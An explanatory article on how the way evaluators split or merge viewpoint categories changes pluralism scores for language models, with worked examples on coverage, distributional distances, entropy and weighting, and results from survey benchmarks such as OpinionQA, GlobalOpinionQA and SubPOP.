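# How the choice of viewpoint categories affects pluralism scores for AI

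## What a pluralism score measures and where categories enter it

A pluralism evaluation tests how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system's answers reflect the variety of opinion among people. The systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Evaluators mostly use questions that facts alone cannot settle, on subjects such as gun control, religion or family life. To compute a score, they usually have to decide first what counts as one view or one group of people. The resulting list of categories is the evaluation's taxonomy. A taxonomy is a partition if its categories do not overlap and together cover everything. A taxonomy's granularity is how finely it divides the views or the people.

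Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the US government should tighten gun control or protect a broad constitutional right to bear arms. The chatbot replies that some people think stricter laws would reduce violence, while others think some regulation is necessary but gun rights deserve protection too. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) used a language model to label answers to contested questions "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Under that kind of scheme, the reply would plausibly be labelled "both" and pass as balanced. But *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found six viewpoints on this question among its US participants. About 61 percent wanted stricter laws and about 5 percent held the mixed position. The reply covers those two views, both of which accept regulation, and omits four others that together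 were held by about a third of participants. It scores 2/6, or 0.33, but about 0.66 with prevalence weighting, which counts each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it.

Three kinds of change can affect a pluralism score. The categories can change, as when two become six. The measure can change, as when the score for the same six categories goes from 0.33 to 0.66 because it now measures the share of people whose viewpoint is present instead of the share of viewpoints present. The questions can also change, and a model that covers opinion on gun control well may do badly on family life. Two published evaluations can differ in all three respects at once, in which case a gap between their scores is weak evidence about the effect of the categories.

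### Three kinds of pluralism and four kinds of score

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard vocabulary, which separates three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable views on a question in one answer. A steerable model can faithfully adopt a stated perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives answers in the same proportions as a population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates the difference with a city considering more car-free streets. Some residents want to expand them broadly, some want to expand them with exemptions, and some want to keep current access. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all three positions. A steerable model, told to prioritize access for people with limited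 mobility, gives a coherent argument based on that priority. A distributionally pluralistic model, asked many times, gives each answer as often as residents do, say 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time.

The name of the first kind comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues define the window for a question x, written W(x), as the set of all reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A model is Overton-pluralistic when its output contains the whole window. Real answers fall short of that, so evaluators compute coverage, the share of listed viewpoints that an answer represents:

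coverage = listed viewpoints present in the answer ÷ all listed viewpoints

The taxonomy affects this fraction in two ways. The length of the list sets the denominator, and the boundaries between categories determine whether a passage counts as a match. A model can also raise its coverage by rambling, so Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity, the share of the answer's viewpoints that people support. An answer that offers ten positions, including all six on a list of six, has a coverage of 1.0 and a validity of 0.6. Both measures leave open who decides which views are reasonable, a difficulty Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. They warn that a model may give false balance if the range of reasonable views is badly drawn.

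For distributional pluralism the usual quantity is a distributional distance, a number for how far a model's answer shares lie from human answer shares. The simplest is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Here P and Q are the two sets of shares and y runs over the answer categories. If residents split 50/30/20 on car-free streets and the model splits 60/30/10, the distance is ½ (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. Many researchers prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages how far each distribution lies from the midpoint between the two. Both measures combine the errors across all categories into one number. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70, 20 and 10 percent of a group choose three answers and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The distance is again only 0.1, although the model never gives the answer that 10 percent of the group chose.

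To score steerable pluralism, evaluators measure how faithfully a model reflects the perspective it was told to take. Human annotators can rate this, or a model trained to score the attribute in question can. If the perspective belongs to a group with known survey answers, Wu and Bodhwani suggest taking the distance between the model's default answers and the group's, then subtracting the distance that remains after the model is told to answer as that group. A positive result means the instruction brought the model closer. Suppose a group splits 70/30 on a question, and a model splits 50/50 by default and 90/10 once steered. The instruction moves the model a long way but overshoots, so the distance is 0.2 before and after, and the result is zero. The categories here are the perspectives a user may request. Sorensen and colleagues note that broad categories invite stereotypes of the people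 they are supposed to represent.

Political tests often use a fourth quantity, a balance score, which measures how evenly an output treats a fixed set of sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that sends a model pairs of requests on one topic from opposing political perspectives, then compares the two replies for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic that run from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grader gives each reply a bias score from 0 to 1 and looks for five faults, including coverage that favours one perspective. In both tests, the company fixed the political spectrum when it wrote the prompts. An output can have a good balance score and still have poor coverage because, as Poole-Dayan and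 colleagues point out, a single centrist answer can look neutral while omitting minority views.

### The decisions behind a score

Taxonomies can sort people or views. OpinionQA, a set of US survey questions, divides respondents into 60 groups by attributes such as age, education and party, while GlobalOpinionQA divides them by country. Both also sort views through the multiple-choice options of each question. Changing either the groups or the options can change the distance between model and public. Poole-Dayan and colleagues combine the two approaches by grouping participants who vote alike on each other's statements and treating each such cluster (a group that an algorithm forms from similar votes or texts) as one viewpoint.

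People seldom choose the viewpoint categories that are applied to them. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) objects that a system can produce varied outputs while the people it affects have no say over its categories. Participants did have a say in one of Mushkani's cases, a two-year project on images of public spaces. They proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. The researchers then used majority votes to turn judgments on these criteria into simple preferences between pairs of images, although neutral judgments were common. Mushkani uses the case to illustrate how meaning is lost in this process, but does not estimate how often the loss distorts a result.

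With a clustering algorithm, researchers choose how to find the categories instead of choosing the categories themselves. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) used an algorithm to find the recurring points in book reviews, without telling it how many to find. They still had to choose the sentence as the unit, the software that converts sentences into numbers, and the clustering method. They computed both coverage and a Jensen–Shannon divergence from the resulting clusters, so the two scores measure different things using the same categories.

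The right number of categories depends on context, as Majer and colleagues write. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on Kialo, a debate site where users file arguments for and against a claim. Its 100 topics hold 762 opinions, 373 for and 389 against, with between 4 and 18 per topic and an average of 7.6. A two-sided taxonomy therefore merges nearly four opinions on each side, on average. But many of these opinions are reasons, and one person can hold several of them at once. For example, "healthcare for all would save lives" is an argument for a policy, and few people who accept it would reject every other argument on that side. An evaluator who replaces the two sides with these opinions therefore gets finer categories but also starts to measure coverage of reasons instead of coverage of positions. When the categories are groups of people, each further division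 also leaves fewer respondents in each group, which makes their answer shares less certain.

Plain coverage weights every viewpoint equally. Anthropic also weights all its prompt pairs equally, though it concedes that an ideal test might weight topics by public opinion or salience. With equal weights, the score depends heavily on where the evaluator draws the boundaries between viewpoints. Wu and Bodhwani observe that splitting one perspective in two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. Weighting viewpoints by prevalence partly avoids this problem, but rare views then barely affect the score.

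Finally, a person or a model must judge whether a view is present in an answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count a viewpoint as covered if the people who hold it rate their own representation at 4 or higher, on average, on a five-point scale. Most other evaluators use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. This is cheap, but the score then depends on how the judge separates one view from the next. Nie and colleagues found that language models tend to overestimate the number of distinct opinions in a passage, which makes them poorly suited to applying a fine taxonomy. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking LLM judges against human assessments, above all for perspectives that the judge is unlikely to handle well.

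### Whose views define success

The reference population is the people whose views define success in an evaluation. It is easy to confuse with the kind of pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani separate it from the objective, which is what the model should do with disagreement, and distinguish three types of reference population: an undivided whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup defined by social or demographic attributes.

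A model can match one reference population and fail to match another on the same data. In a hypothetical case from the survey, two groups of equal size answer a question with options A and B. In the first group 80 percent choose A, and in the second 20 percent do. The model reverses these shares, giving 20 percent for the first group and 80 percent for the second. Over the whole population, both the people and the model choose A half the time, so the distance between them is zero, although it is 0.6 within each group. The errors cancel because the overall shares are a weighted average of the group shares. This relation holds for any partition under a common sampling frame, but not for overlapping groups, whose shares cannot simply be added up.

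Wu and Bodhwani examined 70 works that were public by 14 October 2026 and placed them in a grid of three objectives by three reference populations. Only 29 papers named both an objective and an empirical human reference. Some tested several combinations, so the 29 papers yielded 38 assignments: 4 for Overton, 16 for steerable and 18 for distributional pluralism. Of these assignments, 7 used whole populations as the reference, 17 used countries and regions, and 14 used subgroups.

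All four Overton assignments are in the whole-population column. Besides the paper by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, they are *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada and colleagues, 2026), *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) and *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026). So none of the eligible papers compared coverage of views between countries or measured it separately for a subgroup, such as one religious or age group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited only US participants, but their paper is not in the country column because Wu and Bodhwani class a national sample as a whole population unless the evaluation uses geography as an explicit condition or comparison. The finding that all four fall in one column depends on strict rules. Groups that an algorithm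 infers from votes do not count as subgroups, and papers that don't specify their human reference are left out of the grid. The coding was also done only once, with no second coder. The paper by Yang and colleagues is a borderline case because they describe their aim as distributional, but moving it would still leave the other three Overton assignments in the whole-population column.

### Category systems in use

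The table lists the main taxonomies with an example of each, including two not yet discussed. SPICA, a set of human preference ratings, groups its US raters by party (Democrat or Republican) and by whether they regularly participate in religion. ValuePrism links 31,000 written situations to 218,000 values, rights and duties.

| Category system | Sorts | Who draws the boundaries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
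| Demographic groups | People | Survey designers, through the background questions they ask | OpinionQA |
| Countries | People | States, and the survey institutes that sample them | GlobalOpinionQA |
| Parties | People | The party system and respondents' own affiliation | SPICA |
| Two sides | Views | The evaluator, or users who file arguments as for or against | Anthropic; Nie and colleagues |
| Moral foundations and values | Views | Psychologists with a theory of basic moral concerns, or a language model whose list people then check | ValuePrism |
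| Clusters of people | People, as a stand-in for views | An algorithm working on participants' votes | Poole-Dayan and colleagues |
| Clusters of claims | Views | An algorithm working on written opinions | Majer and colleagues; Mundada and colleagues |

Yang and colleagues compare a model's outputs with individual human responses. Their method needs no predefined categories, so it fits none of these rows.

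## How splitting and merging categories changes a score

Splitting or merging categories can change which of two answers scores higher, even when the answers stay the same. This can happen with coverage, distributional distances and diversity scores, though the mechanism differs.

### Coverage

In an invented example, two chatbots answer the question about gun control. Answer A presents the case for stricter laws and a mixed position. Answer B presents only the case for protecting gun rights, but gives four reasons: self-defence, hunting, distrust of government and the wording of the Constitution. With three categories ("stricter laws", "mixed" and "protect gun rights"), A scores 2/3 and B scores 1/3. If an evaluator splits "protect gun rights" into the four reasons, there are six categories, and B scores 4/6 to A's 2/6.

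In general, if the evaluator splits "protect gun rights" into m parts and B covers them all, the scores are:

coverage of A = 2 ÷ (2 + m)

coverage of B = m ÷ (2 + m)

The answers tie when m is 2, and B leads when m is 3 or more. An evaluator can reverse the ranking of any two answers by splitting a category that only the lower-ranked answer covers, if that category can be split finely enough. But if A covers everything B covers and more, splitting cannot put B ahead, as long as an answer that covers a category also covers all its parts.

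Splitting the category into reasons also changes what the score measures, but the arithmetic would be the same for a split into four positions, such as repealing existing gun laws or keeping them.

Prevalence weighting removes the reversal in this example. Suppose 35 percent of people want stricter laws, 20 percent hold the mixed position and 45 percent want to protect gun rights. A then scores 0.55 and B 0.45. If the evaluator splits the 45 percent by main reason into groups of 20, 10, 10 and 5 percent, B covers all four and still scores 0.45.

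Prevalence weighting keeps scores unchanged after a split only if every answer that covered the original category covers all of its parts, and every answer that didn't covers none of them. Suppose A's case for stricter laws mentioned only background checks, and the evaluator splits "stricter laws" into background checks (20 percent) and bans on certain weapons (15 percent). A now scores 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 and loses to B, because its passage on background checks was enough for the broad category but matches only one of the two narrower ones.

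The number of categories also affects what counts as a good score. As a baseline, Poole-Dayan and colleagues calculated the score of an answer that covers only one viewpoint per question. Without weights, this baseline is 0.169, which corresponds to about six viewpoints per question. With three viewpoints, it would be 0.33. When viewpoints are weighted by prevalence, an answer that covers only the largest one scores 0.524. All eight models in the study beat the unweighted baseline, but only DeepSeek V3 beat the weighted one.

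Weights matter less when coverage is nearly complete, because an answer that covers every category scores 1 whatever the weights are. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measured whether models engage with the values at stake in clinical cases. Mean coverage was 0.86 with equal weights and 0.85 with weights based on physicians' responses.

### Pass marks on group averages

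Poole-Dayan and colleagues apply a pass mark of 4 to each group's average rating. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* uses the same pass mark to score newly trained models. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses 3.75 for factions of simulated lawmakers, who rate statements meant to bridge their differences.

Suppose, in another invented case, that 10 people rate an answer 4.5 and 40 people rate it 3.5, with a pass mark of 4. If they form two groups, the answer covers one of them and its coverage is 1/2. If the evaluator merges the groups, the average rating is:

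(10 × 4.5 + 40 × 3.5) ÷ 50 = 3.7

The merged group fails, so coverage falls from 1/2 to 0. It would still fail if the pass mark were 3.75. The prevalence-weighted score also falls, from 0.2 to 0. If the group sizes were swapped, the merged group would average 4.3 and pass, and coverage would rise from 1/2 to 1.

The average of a merged group always lies between the averages of its parts. If two groups both pass or both fail, the merged group therefore does the same. If one passes and the other fails, the result depends on their sizes and on how far each group's average is from the passing threshold.

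An average can also hide disagreement within a group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a viewpoint as covered if a majority of the people who hold it feel represented, but in practice they use the average rating to decide this. If six of ten people rate an answer 4 and the other four rate it 2, a majority feels represented, yet the average is only 3.2. They suggest that ratings may be noisier in large clusters, which would help explain why models often failed to cover the majority viewpoint. They also found that the ranking of models was stable when they tried other pass marks, but they did not vary the groups in that check.

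### Distances between answer shares

Merging answer categories can never increase total variation. If people choose two answers with shares p₁ and p₂, and a model gives them with shares q₁ and q₂, then:

|(p₁ + p₂) − (q₁ + q₂)| ≤ |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂|

When an evaluator merges categories, errors in opposite directions cancel, and errors in the same direction add up to the same total as before. The table gives an invented example, in percent.

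| | Strongly agree | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Model X | 5 | 45 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Model Y | 35 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 10 |

With five categories, Model X's distance from the people is 0.40 and Model Y's is 0.10. If the evaluator merges the two kinds of agreement and the two kinds of disagreement, the people and Model X both split 50/20/30, so Model X's distance drops to 0. Model Y splits 60/15/25, and its distance stays at 0.10. Merging cannot increase either distance, but here it reduces only Model X's, which makes Model X closer to the people than Model Y.

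The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence follows the same rule. It measures how badly one distribution predicts data drawn from another:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) ÷ Q(y)]

The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages two KL terms, so the rule holds for it too. With five categories, the KL divergence between the people and Model X is 0.81 bits and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.17 bits. Both are 0 with three categories.

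Mathematicians call this rule the data-processing inequality. As *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) explains, transforming data can only reduce the ability to tell two distributions apart. Merging categories is one such transformation. *Data processing makes POVMs coarser and observational entropies larger* (2022), a physics paper, gives a short proof for KL divergence. It splits the divergence into two parts:

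KL over fine categories = KL over merged categories + average KL inside each merged category

The last term is never negative, so merging cannot increase the divergence. Merging leaves the divergence unchanged only if the model divides each merged category in the same proportions as people do.

In Wu and Bodhwani's example, people split 70/20/10 and a model predicts 70/30/0. The KL divergence from people to model is infinite because the model gives no probability to an answer that some people choose. If an evaluator merges the last two answers, both distributions become 70/30 and the divergence is zero. With a single category, every model would match every population perfectly. A small distance measured with broad categories is therefore weak evidence that a model reflects public opinion.

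Evaluators can still have good reasons to use coarse categories. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reduced the ten-point scales of the World Values Survey, an international survey of values, to two categories because the models' answers on the long scales were noisy, flat or bunched at the extremes in pilot tests. The evaluators rejected three and four categories because the cut-points would have been arbitrary. They merged the human answers to match the models' two-way outputs. This changed the question for the models as well as the categories, and a model may respond differently to a two-option question. The data-processing inequality would apply if the evaluators had instead merged ten-point answers from both people and models.

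Finer categories also increase the chance differences between a sample and its population. If 100 respondents choose among equally popular options, the expected total variation distance is about 0.04 with two options and 0.12 with ten. A model that matched the population exactly would therefore look worse with ten options. Wu and Bodhwani recommend accounting for this uncertainty instead of treating survey percentages as exact.

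### Merging groups of people

Errors can also cancel when an evaluator merges groups of people. The distance for the merged population can never exceed the average of the group distances, weighted by group size, but it can be far smaller. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical case of a model that reverses the preferences of two equal groups, the average is 0.6 and the merged distance is 0.

*Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports a milder pattern in real data. It compared a survey simulator built on a language model with human respondents, using a coefficient that equals 1 for perfect agreement. The coefficient was 0.85 for the whole sample, 0.69 for the oldest respondents and 0.40 for conservatives. The subgroups were small, and the paper calls the gaps only suggestive. The coefficient also does not measure the distance between answer shares, so the result is only analogous to Wu and Bodhwani's case.

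### Order and spacing

Total variation, KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence ignore the order of the answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which introduced OpinionQA, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) considered this misleading for survey questions. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal". The total variation distance is then 1 both for a model that always answers "a fair amount" and for one that always answers "not at all", although "a fair amount" is much closer to what people said.

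Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance instead. This is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. They numbered the N options from 1 to N and divided the distance by its maximum, N − 1. On a four-option question, the result is 1/3 for the model that answers "a fair amount" and 1 for the model that answers "not at all".

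These numbers depend on where the evaluator places the options. If "a fair amount" sits at 1.5 instead of 2, the distance for that model falls from 1/3 to 1/6. Santurkar and colleagues placed final options such as "neither" at the mean of the other positions and compared refusals separately. These choices are reasonable for an ordered scale, but a list of parties or religions often has no obvious order. Sorensen and colleagues accept Jensen–Shannon, KL or Wasserstein as a measure of distributional pluralism. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distances and their average.

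Merging categories can increase a Wasserstein distance if the evaluator sets the distance between the first and last options to 1. Suppose everyone chooses option 2 of four and a model always chooses option 3. The distance is 1/3. If the evaluator merges options 1 and 2, and options 3 and 4, the people and the model are at opposite ends of a two-option scale, and the distance is 1. Merging categories can make a model look either better or worse on this measure.

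### Entropy and diversity

Researchers often measure diversity with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more categories:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers in each category and H is the entropy in bits. The effective number of categories, 2^H, is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy.

If an evaluator splits the categories, the chain rule gives the new entropy:

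H over fine categories = H over coarse categories + average H inside each coarse category

Splitting coarse categories adds the average entropy within them, weighted by each category's share of the answers. Suppose a model's answers are evenly divided between two sides, which gives 1 bit. If the evaluator then splits each side into four equally common reasons, the entropy of the same answers rises to 1 + 2 = 3 bits, and the effective number of categories rises from two to eight. Two thirds of the new total comes from the finer division.

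The effect can also be large with realistic shares, such as those Poole-Dayan and colleagues found for gun control. If an evaluator keeps the 61 percent and 5 percent viewpoints but merges the other four into one category, the entropy is about 1.18 bits. Keeping those four separate adds at most 0.68 bits, which happens if they are equally common. In that case, more than a third of the 1.86-bit total comes from dividing a category that holds about a third of the people.

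*Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment with examples from ecology, shows why percentage changes in entropy are a poor guide to lost diversity. In one example, 16 islands of equal size each have an effective number of four species, and no two islands share any species. If an oil company destroys the wildlife on half of the islands, the overall effective number of species falls by 50 percent, from 64 to 32, but the entropy falls by only about 17 percent, from 6 bits to 5. The effective number is easier to interpret, but it still depends on how finely biologists divide the species, and it doubles if they split each one into two equally common subspecies.

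Dividing entropy by its maximum does not solve the problem either. An even split between two sides scores 1. If an evaluator splits one of those sides into four equal parts, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for five categories is 2.32 bits, and the score falls to 0.86. One attempted remedy is to use similarity-sensitive diversity measures, in which categories that resemble one another add less to the score.

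### Equal weights and the principle of indifference

Unweighted coverage is the probability that a category picked at random from the list appears in the answer, so each of K categories has a weight of 1/K. The principle of indifference leads to the same weights. It is an old rule that assigns equal probability to all possibilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another.

When someone gives each possibility equal probability, the result depends on how they list the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour could give "red" a probability of 1/2 if the options are "red" and "not red", or 1/4 if they are "red", "blue", "green" and "other". In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a geometric version of this problem. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Three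 natural ways of choosing the chord give 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4.

An evaluator can defend equal weights without appealing to ignorance by arguing that, if the aim is to present every reasonable view, each one deserves a place however few people hold it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* gives each faction equal weight so that a minority faction's size doesn't affect how much it counts. But an evaluator can't apply this argument until someone has decided what counts as one view. Clone-robust weights are meant to make that decision matter less by reducing the influence of near-duplicate categories.

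Psychologists have found that people's probability judgements also depend on how the possibilities are split into categories. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen report five studies and suggest that people typically start by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Fox and two other colleagues describe several of the experiments in a chapter of Zwick and Rapoport's *Experimental Business Research* (2005).

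In one experiment, members of the Decision Analysis Society estimated how many members the society would have in five years. Half of them saw four ranges up to 1,000 members and one above. The other half saw one range up to 1,000 and four above. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12 percent in the first group and 27 percent in the second, summed over the four ranges. Weighting all five ranges equally would have given 20 and 80 percent. Splitting the ranges differently therefore changed the experts' estimates, but much less than it would have changed the result of equal weighting.

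Knowledge reduced the effect in another experiment. Business students estimated how likely two stock indexes were to end the year in each of four ranges. Some saw one range for values up to 4,000, and others saw three. For the Jakarta index, which the students typically said they knew nothing about, the median probability of closing at or below 4,000 was 25 percent with one range and 75 percent with three, exactly what equal weights for the four ranges would give. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the medians were 25 and 50 percent.

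Splitting an option into separate items can raise its total probability even when the split doesn't remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. Fox and Clemen tested this by asking which business school would be the next to top a magazine's ranking. Naming schools such as Harvard and Stanford within a single "not Wharton" option did not increase the probability people gave it, but asking for a separate probability for each of those schools did increase their total.

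The same problem arises when people assign importance weights, which is closer to what an evaluator does. In a 1988 study reviewed in the chapter, one group judging possible jobs gave "job security" a weight of 0.30. Another group saw it split into the stability of the firm and personal job security, and gave the two parts weights of 0.20 and 0.24, or 0.44 in total. Asking experts or the public to judge how much weight each viewpoint deserves may therefore bring back the dependence on categories that prevalence weighting is meant to reduce. Counting how many people hold each view avoids this bias.

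Partition dependence has also appeared when people bet. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment in which participants traded on the temperature in Münster, Germany. The average prices implied a probability of 0.354 for 20 to 23.9 degrees Celsius and 0.496 for 24 degrees or more, a total of 0.85. The price for the combined range implied a probability of only 0.707.

A recent replication suggests that the effect is real but that early studies overstated its size. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) used 603 US participants to repeat four studies from a 2003 paper by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) reports that seven of the eleven estimated effects went in the original direction but were smaller, and two were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

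The mathematics proves that changing the categories alone can reverse a ranking of pluralism scores, but not how often this happens, which depends on the views in real answers and the taxonomies evaluators would plausibly use. Published rankings also change from one test to another. In the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini came first on 15 political questions but last, with prevalence weights, on 45 questions about subjects such as work, religion and family. However, both the questions and the viewpoints differed between these tests. To isolate the effect of the categories, researchers have to score the same answers to the same questions under several taxonomies.

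## Surveys that group people by demography, party or country

Opinion surveys let researchers score the same answers under several taxonomies, because pollsters record each respondent's age, education, party or country along with their opinions.

### From a poll question to a score

Most survey benchmarks follow the procedure that Santurkar and colleagues used for OpinionQA:

1. Choose a multiple-choice question from a poll.
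2. Work out what share of each group chose each answer. Survey weights correct for kinds of people the pollster reached too often or too rarely.
3. Give the model the question with lettered answers and record how probable each letter is as the next piece of text. Rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Compute the distance between the model's shares and the group's shares.
5. Average over all the questions, then repeat for the other groups. Some evaluators also average over groups to get a single number for the model.

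Suppose 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a group choose the four answers to a question, in order, and a model gives them 20, 30, 30 and 20 percent. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.5 steps out of a possible 3, or about 0.17. OpinionQA subtracts the result from 1, so the model scores 0.83 on the question.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

OpinionQA contains 1,498 questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Santurkar and colleagues used it to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and with 60 demographic groups. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

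Models without feedback training gave answers closest to those of moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of these models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, even where people within every group disagreed. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually improved the match a little, but the gaps between groups remained.

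In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues applied the same approach to countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. They tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they asked how someone from a named country would respond, the answers moved towards that country's. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish had no such effect. Asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to Americans' than to Russians'.

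### Evenly spread answers and sampling noise

Later research has changed how both sets of results should be read. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. The models tended to favour the answer labelled "A", whatever its content. Averaging over different answer orders removed this bias, but the models' answers then moved towards equal shares for every option. GPT-4's answers came closest to the human data, but on 19 of the 25 questions they were still closer to equal shares than to the census data.

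A model that spreads its answers evenly will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided, even if it has no information about that group. If the model gives 25 percent to each of four answers, its total variation distance is 0.10 from a group that splits 30/30/20/20 and 0.45 from one that splits 70/20/5/5.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in the survey data behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Among the income, ideology and religion groups in the Pew polls, people on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics gave the most evenly spread answers, and the untuned models had seemed to represent these groups best. People over 65 and widowed people, whom every model had seemed to represent badly, gave some of the least evenly spread answers. Santurkar and colleagues' results held when they reordered the answers, but that does not rule out evenness as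 the explanation, because the pattern appears with and without reordering. Three large feedback-trained models departed from the pattern when the answers stayed in their original order, so it may describe larger models less well.

Merging two groups that disagree spreads their combined answers more evenly. A model that answers almost at random will therefore tend to look more representative of a broad category than of the narrower groups inside it.

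SubPOP is the main successor to OpinionQA as a source of training data. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) presents the dataset, which contains 3,362 US survey questions and about 70,000 sets of group answers. Most of the questions come from Pew, but 133 come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, to test whether a model's predictions carry over to other surveys.

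Suh and colleagues also calculated two reference points for interpreting these distances. On OpinionQA questions, giving every answer an equal share produces an average Wasserstein distance of 0.178. Resampling the human respondents and comparing them with the original sample produces 0.031, so even a perfect model should not be expected to reach zero. Without training on survey data, the best of the four models tested reached 0.138, which is closer to the equal-shares figure than to the resampling figure. Some combinations of model and prompt did worse than equal shares. Training on SubPOP reduced the best distance to 0.094.

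### Groups that answer alike

A model's scores for two groups cannot differ by more than the distance between the groups. This follows from the triangle inequality, which holds for the Wasserstein, total variation and Jensen–Shannon distances. If people aged 30 to 49 and those aged 50 to 64 differ by 0.02 on average, no model can score 0.03 higher for one than for the other. Two groups may therefore get near-identical scores simply because their opinions are similar.

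In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) report scores for many groupings of the same respondents. They asked models to write out the percentage of people who would choose each answer, instead of relying on next-word probabilities. For the scores below, the prompt did not mention any group, so a model's answers stayed the same from one grouping to the next. Each score is an average over five models (Claude 3.5, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2, Mistral Large and OLMo 2, all since superseded), and 100 is a perfect match. The first five rows use OpinionQA. The last uses a global survey about science and health, so its gap also reflects different questions.

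| Grouping | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap | Ranking of the five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US region | Midwest, 83.1 | West, 84.2 | 1.1 | Same in all groups |
| Education | High school graduates, 82.3 | Some college, 84.0 | 1.7 | Same in all groups |
| Age | 65 and over, 82.7 | 18 to 29, 85.1 | 2.4 | Same in all groups |
| Party | Republicans, 80.2 | Democrats and independents, 83.1 | 2.9 | Changes |
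| Ideology | Very conservative, 76.8 | Moderate, 83.9 | 7.1 | Changes |
| World region | Central Africa, 69.7 | Western Europe, 86.3 | 16.6 | Changes |

Scores differ far more between models than between most groups. On OpinionQA questions, the models' overall scores run from 65.4 for OLMo 2 to 91.7 for Claude 3.5, and the range is still 6.7 points without OLMo 2. When Americans are grouped by age, education or region, the models rank in the same order in all 14 groups: Claude, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMo. When they are grouped by ideology or party, Llama scores higher than Qwen among liberals and Democrats. When people are grouped by world region, Claude ranks first in Central Africa but fourth in Western Europe.

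These rankings are fragile, since each group's score rests on only four to six test examples. But the much larger set of questions used by Santurkar and colleagues shows a similar effect for ideology. Among very conservative people, text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and came last of nine models. Among liberals, it scored 0.721 and came seventh. However, an early OpenAI system called ada came first in all five ideological groups.

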